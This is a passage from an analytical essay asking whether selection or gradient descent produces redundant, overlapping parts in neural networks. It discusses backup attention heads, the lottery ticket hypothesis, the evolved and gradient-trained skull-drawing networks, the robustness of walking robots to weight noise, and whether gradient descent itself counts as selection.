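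More heads in the same role don't guarantee more self-repair, which was weaker in the larger Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested.

### Dating the first backups

No published study seems to have established when a backup head first appears in training. The methods researchers use to track components would mostly miss backup heads. Tigges and colleagues found their circuits with a gradient-based method, which would miss a fully dormant backup because such a head has no gradient. Ablating single heads does little better, as Gong and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

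There is better evidence for when copy suppression begins, and copy suppression causes part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage in training when Pythia models do worse than chance at choosing between two names. It looks at earlier versions of the head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the finished model. In Pythia-160M, when the model was most often wrong, this head gave only 0.9% of its attention to the repeated name and barely lowered the name's score. One thousand steps later, as the model began to recover, the head gave the name 85% of its attention, and its effect on the name's score had grown about fortyfold. The 410M and 1B models showed the same contrast, though with fewer saved versions to date the change.

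This order suggests that suppression forms once copying has started to cause errors, when suppression would be useful to the intact model. The order therefore fits the view that repair through reduced erasure is a by-product. However, tracing one head backwards can't rule out that another head did the suppressing earlier and then lost the role, as heads in these models often do.

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) followed GPT-2 small as it learned new facts and found that the number of mover heads, which copy information to the last position, rose from almost none and then levelled off. This count doesn't separate primary heads from backups.

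A head's attention pattern can also be a poor guide to when it starts to matter. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) gives two opposite examples:

- After 1,000 steps, a set of heads in OLMo-1B that would later attend to the first token of a text hardly did so yet. Ablating them already lowered accuracy far more than ablating comparable heads.
- After 512 steps, the previous-token heads of Pythia-1B had a clear previous-token pattern. Ablating them did no damage, and the model's error even fell.

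A researcher could find out when backup heads form by repeating the experiment of Gong and colleagues on each saved version of a Pythia model. If backups compete with the name-movers but develop more slowly, they should begin to copy names at about the same time as the name-movers. If they form to copy names that the name-movers miss, they should begin later. The researcher would need to identify the name-movers again in each version, since the heads change during training.

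### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Selection needs pre-existing variants, and a randomly initialised network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), holds that some of these subnetworks, called winning tickets, happen to have starting weights suited to learning. On this hypothesis, large networks learn well partly because they contain more tickets. This is the strongest case for saying that training selects among variants, and Nielson and Elton cite it in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) as a sign that researchers increasingly understand training as search.

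Frankle and Carbin tested the hypothesis in four steps:

1. Train a large network from random weights.
2. Remove the connections whose trained weights are smallest.
3. Return the remaining weights to the values they had before training.
4. Train this smaller network alone.

On small image-recognition tasks, the smaller networks learned about as well as the full ones. In a control, networks with the same connections but new random starting weights did worse. The advantage therefore came from both the remaining connections and their particular starting values, which were set before training.

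There are two well-known objections to the lottery ticket experiment. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu et al., 2018) reports that, with a better-chosen learning rate, the original starting weights were no better than fresh random ones. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle et al., 2020) reports that in larger networks, resetting the weights to their original values often fails, but resetting them to their values after a little training works. If the useful variants exist only after some training, gradient descent has already helped to make them, which weakens the case for prior variants in the networks that most resemble modern ones.

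Another objection is that the experiment shows a subnetwork could succeed alone, but not that the original training selected it over others. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together during that training and discards none. The researchers keep the better variants themselves afterwards, using the trained weights to decide which connections to discard.

In the two-path network with c = (1, 0.5), if we remove the weaker path, reset the stronger one to 0.01 and train again, the stronger path reaches the target and so passes the test for a winning ticket. The weaker path would also reach the target if trained alone, but it would take a little over twice as long. In the model of Singh and colleagues, each of the eight heads also learned the task by itself, so all eight could be winning tickets, although their starting weights affected how fast they learned.

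Starting weights influence which circuit forms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analyses simplified transformers in which several circuits could do the same induction task. The starting weights decided which circuit formed, and near a boundary, small differences in those weights could change the outcome. The paper describes this as only a partial explanation of winning tickets. The result does show that differences present before training can be decisive, but an instructional process can also end in different places depending on where it starts.

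An experiment by Singh and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They trained the second layer of their model from its original starting weights, with a fixed first layer taken from a fully trained model. Learning was much faster when the fully trained model had started from the same random weights than when it had started from different ones. A selectionist could say that training had built on matching parts already present by chance. But gradient descent could equally well have shaped the first layer to fit whatever the second layer happened to contain.

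The case for prior variants is stronger when a model has already learned something else. *Structural analysis of an all-purpose question answering model* (2021) compares a model trained on many question-answering tasks with versions trained on one task each. Many of the same attention heads were the most important in both, and the paper notes that some may already have held useful knowledge from the model's earlier general training. Such heads are variants with respect to the new task because they did not form in response to it. Gradient descent still changes them during the new training, so selection among them would be only part of the explanation.

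The strong lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that can do the task without any training of its weights. Finding that subnetwork by removing connections is selection in the strict sense, because it only keeps some variants and discards others. Researchers have proved versions of the hypothesis for several kinds of network, and *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) covers attention. But these results concern what random networks contain, and people do not train language models by removing connections from a random network.

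Even if the original lottery ticket hypothesis is true of language models, it doesn't yet explain their spare components. Researchers can remove the connections outside a winning ticket without much harm, but those connections may do nothing, like yeast's galactose genes when the yeast is growing on glucose. To show that they are spare components, a researcher would have to remove the winning ticket instead and test whether the remaining connections can still do the task.

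## Networks shaped by selection compared with networks shaped by gradients

Nearly all the evidence on degeneracy and redundancy in artificial networks comes from networks trained by gradient descent. To find out whether selection has a distinct effect, researchers need to compare these networks with ones that evolved through variation and selection to do the same task. If selection produces more degeneracy than other processes do, the evolved networks should have more parts with overlapping functions. Two sets of experiments come close to this comparison, although the researchers designed them to answer other questions.

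### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then mutated the parents' networks by changing weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. After many rounds, visitors arrived at a network that draws a skull.

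Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rewrote this network in regular layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same layers from new random weights by gradient descent until the output matched the original picture. Because the only input is a pixel's position, they could draw the activity of every hidden neuron as a picture and compare the two computations in full.

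In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Features such as the mouth appear once and affect the whole skull. Its neurons contain only 24 distinct patterns, and neurons that don't introduce a new pattern pass along an existing one. In the gradient-trained network, symmetry appears only in the output layer, and the earlier layers hold a disorderly patchwork of many more patterns.

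The two networks also responded differently to changes in single weights. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth, another made the skull wink, and most changes left the picture symmetrical. In the gradient-trained network, almost every change distorted the skull and broke the symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of network fractured because separate parts of it encode the same information, such as the shape of each half of the skull. They also call it entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. They hypothesise that conventional gradient training tends to produce such networks, including large language models.

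The gradient-trained network has more duplicated machinery, but the comparison does not show that it is more degenerate, so it does not contradict the idea that selection yields more degeneracy. Kumar and colleagues describe fracture as "different mechanisms for achieving the same function", which is close to the definition of degeneracy, but the parts that draw the left and right halves of the skull work on different pixels. They are degenerate only if either could do the same job in some context, and nothing in the comparison suggests that one could replace the other.

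The evolved network's tolerance of weight changes isn't a sign of spare neurons either. The picture stays symmetrical because both halves depend on the same neurons, so losing one would presumably damage both halves. An experimenter could look for spare neurons in both networks by silencing neurons one at a time and then in pairs, as in the double-knockout test in yeast.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models has the same gap. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but it gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 no longer made this error. They infer that GPT-3 used separate mechanisms for the two sums. If they are right, the working mechanism did not compensate when the other failed, as a backup would.

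### What else differed between the skulls

The two skull networks differ in more than whether selection or gradient descent shaped them. Visitors to Picbreeder had no fixed target. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, and a picture with eyes and a mouth came before anything that looked like a skull. Visitors probably liked symmetry and chose pictures that had it, and later pictures inherited it. NEAT also starts with very small networks and gradually adds to them, whereas gradient descent began with every neuron in place and its weights random. The extra patterns in the gradient-trained network may simply reflect the extra neurons available from the start.

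Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that separates some of these factors. Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human selection. These networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals that drew the same images. Selection produced both sets of networks, so the extra size seems to come from aiming at a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect fracture in evolutionary algorithms too, and they suggest that gradient descent might avoid it by pursuing novelty instead of a single objective.

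This weakens the skull comparison as evidence for or against selection. It also leaves a puzzle for Edelman and Gally's claim. Natural evolution has no fixed target, so Picbreeder resembles it more closely than the 2011 experiment does, yet Picbreeder produced the leaner networks. The comparison covers only the skull and two other images in depth.

### Walking robots and weight noise

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, compared three ways of training a network to make a simulated humanoid robot walk:

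- **A genetic algorithm** keeps a population of 12,501 networks. In each generation, the best 5% survive, and copies of them with small random changes form the next generation.
- **An evolution strategy (ES)** keeps one set of weights. It makes thousands of randomly altered copies, tests each, and moves the weights in the direction that the better copies suggest. It then throws all the copies away.
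- **TRPO**, a reinforcement learning method, uses gradient descent to make actions that led to higher reward more likely.

Lehman and colleagues used each of the three methods to train ten networks with the same architecture, which has about 167,000 weights, to about the same score of 6,000. They then made 1,000 copies of each network, added random noise to each copy's weights, and measured how well the copies walked. A network's robustness score is the median performance of its altered copies divided by the original network's performance.

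The ES networks were the most robust, followed by the TRPO networks and then the genetic algorithm's, and the differences were statistically significant. The TRPO networks scored higher than the genetic algorithm's even when the latter were tested with noise about one-ninth as large, the size used during their evolution.

The genetic algorithm is the clearest case of selection here because it keeps better variants and discards worse ones, but its networks were the most fragile. TRPO never altered weights at random, yet its networks tolerated such changes better. Selection is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

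Lehman and colleagues attribute the robustness of ES networks to the quantity that the method maximises. Ordinary gradient methods try to improve the reward f(θ) of one set of weights θ. ES tries to improve the average reward of a cloud of altered copies,

J(θ) = average of f(θ + ε),

where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. They illustrated the difference with a ring of high reward around a hole with no reward. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole, the worst place for a single network, because most of the cloud then landed on the ring. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as an ordinary gradient method did.

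*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) is compatible with the result from Lehman and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. It argues that ES matches a finite-difference method, which estimates a slope by changing the weights and measuring the effect on the reward, except for a term that averages out as the number of copies grows. The finite-difference method in that proof uses the same random noise as ES, so with a large σ it also measures the average over a wide cloud. Lehman and colleagues were comparing ES with methods that use tiny changes. When σ is small, ES behaves like ordinary gradient descent.

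### Whether robustness to noise produces spare parts

A network can tolerate small changes in every weight without having spare parts, and this tolerance is a form of parameter degeneracy. In the two-weight network that multiplies its input by 6, adding noise of variance σ² to both weights, a and b, causes an average squared error of about σ² × (a² + b²) for an input of 1. This is 37σ² for a = 1 and b = 6, but only 12σ² if both weights are about 2.45. A method that rewards robustness would favor the second solution, which has no more spare parts than the first.

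However, pressure for robustness can spread the work across several parts. The table gives the average squared error, in units of σ², that small noise causes when two equally useful paths must together supply an output of 1 and the weights within each path are equal.

| Split between the two paths | Two weights in each path | Three weights in each path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.88 and 0.12 | 2.00 | 2.71 |
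| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.38 |

When each path has two weights, noise does not favour any split between the paths. When each has three, the error under noise is smallest when the paths contribute equally. Gradient descent without noise can leave a split as uneven as 0.88 and 0.12, so a method like evolution strategies (ES) would push the network towards a more even split. An even split leaves more working capacity in both paths, but it is not self-repair.

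This pressure comes from the noise. Gradient descent could minimise the same average error without competing variants if the training program added noise to the weights at each step. If ES networks were found to share their work more evenly, this would be evidence that selection caused it only if gradient descent with the same noise gave a different result.

Lehman and colleagues say that a genetic algorithm can also develop robustness if mutation rates are high and the best networks are not copied unchanged into the next generation. Networks that are easily damaged by mutation then have mostly bad offspring, so lineages of more robust networks win. Their own genetic algorithm could not benefit from this because larger mutations destabilised its evolution.

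Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights, without backpropagation. Researchers could therefore compare selection and gradients more directly by fine-tuning one copy of a model with ES and another with reinforcement learning on the same task, then ablating heads in both and comparing the self-repair. Gradient descent would still have built most of the heads in both copies, since fine-tuning starts from a trained model. A cleaner test would be to start from random weights and use each method to train a very small transformer, such as the two-layer model in which Singh and colleagues found eight overlapping induction heads.

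### Small random mutations follow the gradient

In one case, selection and gradient descent can't leave different marks. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple form of evolution follows the gradient on average when the mutations are small. The procedure uses a single network:

1. Add a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every weight.
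2. Calculate the change in the error, ΔU.
3. Keep the new weights with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)), and otherwise go back to the old ones. The constant β sets how strict the selection is.
4. Repeat.

The method never calculates a gradient, and the mutations are as likely to hurt as to help. A network with one weight makes it easy to see where the direction comes from. Suppose the error rises with slope g as the weight increases. The program always keeps a mutation ε that lowers the weight, and keeps one that raises it with probability of about 1 − βgε. If it kept every mutation, the average change would be zero. Rejecting some of the upward ones shifts the average by −βg times the mean of ε² over the upward half, which is σ²/2. The average change is therefore

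−(βσ²/2) × g,

the same as a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Whitelam and colleagues show that this holds for any number of weights and any architecture, with random noise added to the path. If the program keeps a mutation only when the error does not rise, the average step still points down the gradient but has a fixed length of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Their simulations found the correspondence with mutations of ordinary size as well, in both shallow and deep networks.

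The equivalence is with noisy gradient descent, and the noise can be large. Under the strict rule, the random part of a step has a variance of σ²/2 for each weight. For a network the size of GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, the random part of one step would be about 7,900σ long, compared with 0.4σ for the part that follows the gradient. A single evolved network of that size would therefore end up far from the path of ordinary gradient descent, even though the average over many runs would follow it. If the evolved network had more overlap than an ordinary one, the noise might be responsible, and the right control would be gradient descent with the same noise.

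Where the two processes coincide, they produce the same networks with the same probabilities. No test of the finished network, including ablation and measures of degeneracy, could then show which process made it, because the likelihood ratio for any finding is exactly 1. The earlier example of two programmers with identical parameters is a special case of this.

The equivalence also limits what Edelman and Gally can claim. If selection by small mutations inevitably produces degeneracy, then so does gradient descent with the right noise. If degeneracy is linked to selection in particular, the link would have to come from something outside the proof. Whitelam and colleagues note that the proof does not cover populations of networks that exchange information or mutations that change a network's wiring. Natural evolution has populations, recombination and changes in the number of genes, so the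 2001 argument could still be true of organisms for reasons that don't apply to a single mutating network.

### Whether gradient descent is itself selection

Some researchers think that gradient descent is already a kind of selection, in which case the comparison so far has been between two kinds of selection. Rudy Arthur makes the most explicit case. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, wants to explain adaptation in things that do not reproduce or form populations, such as a grove of cloned trees or the Earth's climate. He proposes that a system undergoes cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

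- Its features vary randomly over time.
- Some states persist longer than others.
- A state persists for about as long as the states just before it did, so that the system does not lose its progress at every change.

Arthur argues that selection does not need a population. His simplest example is a single lock, with no reproduction, that has 23 letter wheels and a target phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take around 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, a worst-case estimate is about ten minutes.

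He then applies the conditions to stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a random sample of the training data, so the weights vary. Weights far from the best values have larger gradients and change faster, so better weights persist longer. Because the learning rate is small, each state resembles the last.

Arthur considers the objection that these changes are not random, because the gradient biases them towards improvement. He replies that including biased search does little harm, and compares it with selective breeding, where people control the variation in offspring. This reply is weak because a breeder chooses which animals reproduce, but the mutations in their offspring are not directed towards the breeder's aims. Breeding works by rejecting variants, and gradient descent has no variants to reject.

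Training also meets the condition on random variation only because of an incidental feature, the use of a random sample of the data at each step. If the program used all the data each time, the weights would change without randomness, and training would no longer meet Arthur's conditions. The weights would still follow the gradient, though, and in a small network the outcome might be much the same.

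Arthur's conditions may also be too easy to meet. A cup of coffee cools more slowly as it nears room temperature, so temperatures close to that of the room persist longer. Draughts add some random variation, and the temperature changes only a little from one second to the next. The equation for cooling has the same form as gradient descent on a squared error. Arthur might accept this case, since he accepts a model planet whose daisies keep its temperature steady. But if cooling coffee undergoes cumulative selection, we learn very little about gradient descent by calling it selection.

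Whether gradient descent counts as selection matters less for degeneracy than whether the steps of the 2001 argument apply to it. That argument needs a varied population, which Arthur's account deliberately does without, and backpropagation corrects each weight separately. Arthur also doesn't think that cumulative selection always adds structure. He cites genome streamlining, in which selection removes parts by favouring shorter DNA. So even if gradient descent is cumulative selection, his account doesn't imply that it should produce overlapping parts.

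### Random starting weights as the variants

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, suggest that a network's random starting weights form a large pool of variants, and that gradient descent amplifies the useful ones and weakens the others. On this view, large networks learn well because they start with so much variation, an idea close to the lottery ticket hypothesis.

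This proposal matches the definition of a selectionist explanation better than Arthur's, because the variants exist before the environment acts on them. It resembles Edelman's theory of the brain and shares its limitation that variation arises only once. Erden and Faltings use this limitation to explain why networks lose old skills when they learn new tasks. The networks can't generate new variation locally, so new learning overwrites what is already there.

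Arthur would not count this process as cumulative selection, because he requires continual variation. He excludes a sieve that sorts a fixed collection of beads, and a fixed pool of starting weights is like such a collection. Arthur finds variation in the training updates, but Erden and Faltings deny that training generates any new variation of the needed kind.

The word "amplify" fits some networks better than others. The growth of the paths in the two-path network looks like selection among existing variants. But gradient descent can also move a weight from −0.5 to 1, which reverses its sign and produces a value that was not in the initial pool. Large networks probably contain both kinds of change, so the proposal would need a measure of how much of a trained circuit was present at the start.

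Erden and Faltings do not treat gradient descent as fully equivalent to biological variation and selection. They recommend that future AI systems learn through local variation and selection "instead of a universal gradient signal", which implies that present systems do not. In a longer paper, *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), they compare machine learning with evolutionary theory but warn against matching populations, organisms and genotypes one-to-one with parts of machine learning. They also describe evolution as sampling nearby possibilities at random and learning as following the gradient.

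### The case against calling it selection

The opposing case is simpler: gradient descent produces no variants to choose among. The table compares it with the other training methods.

| Method | Random variants during training | What happens to the worse variants |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Yes | The program discards them |
| Mutation and acceptance | Yes | The program usually goes back to the old weights |
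| Evolution strategy | Yes | The program discards all variants after using their scores to choose a direction |
| Gradient descent | No | There are none |

The evolution strategy is a borderline case, because it tests variants but keeps none of them. Gradient descent doesn't test any. Random sampling of the data makes its steps vary, but the program takes every step it calculates without comparing it with alternatives. When a step increases the error, a later calculation corrects it. Gradient descent is a form of instruction, because information about the error shapes the weights directly.

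This distinction holds despite the equivalence result, because a selectionist explanation is a claim about a network's history. Under the strict rule and with very small mutations, the program rejects about half of all proposed mutations because they raise the error. Gradient descent reaches the same place on average without rejecting anything.

On this view, the spare parts in gradient-trained networks arose without selection among variants during training, so degeneracy, where it exists, does not require such selection. On the view of Arthur, or of Erden and Faltings, the same networks are products of selection, and the finding is consistent with Edelman and Gally's claim. But the finding then gives no reason to prefer selection to gradient training, its main rival in machine learning, because gradient training also counts as selection. A selectionist who accepts this second view can still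 test the claim by comparing forms of selection that differ in the features the 2001 argument relies on, such as a population whose members survive or fail as wholes. The genetic algorithm in the walking experiment had such a population, and its networks tolerated changes worst. An ablation study of those networks would show whether they also had fewer spare parts.
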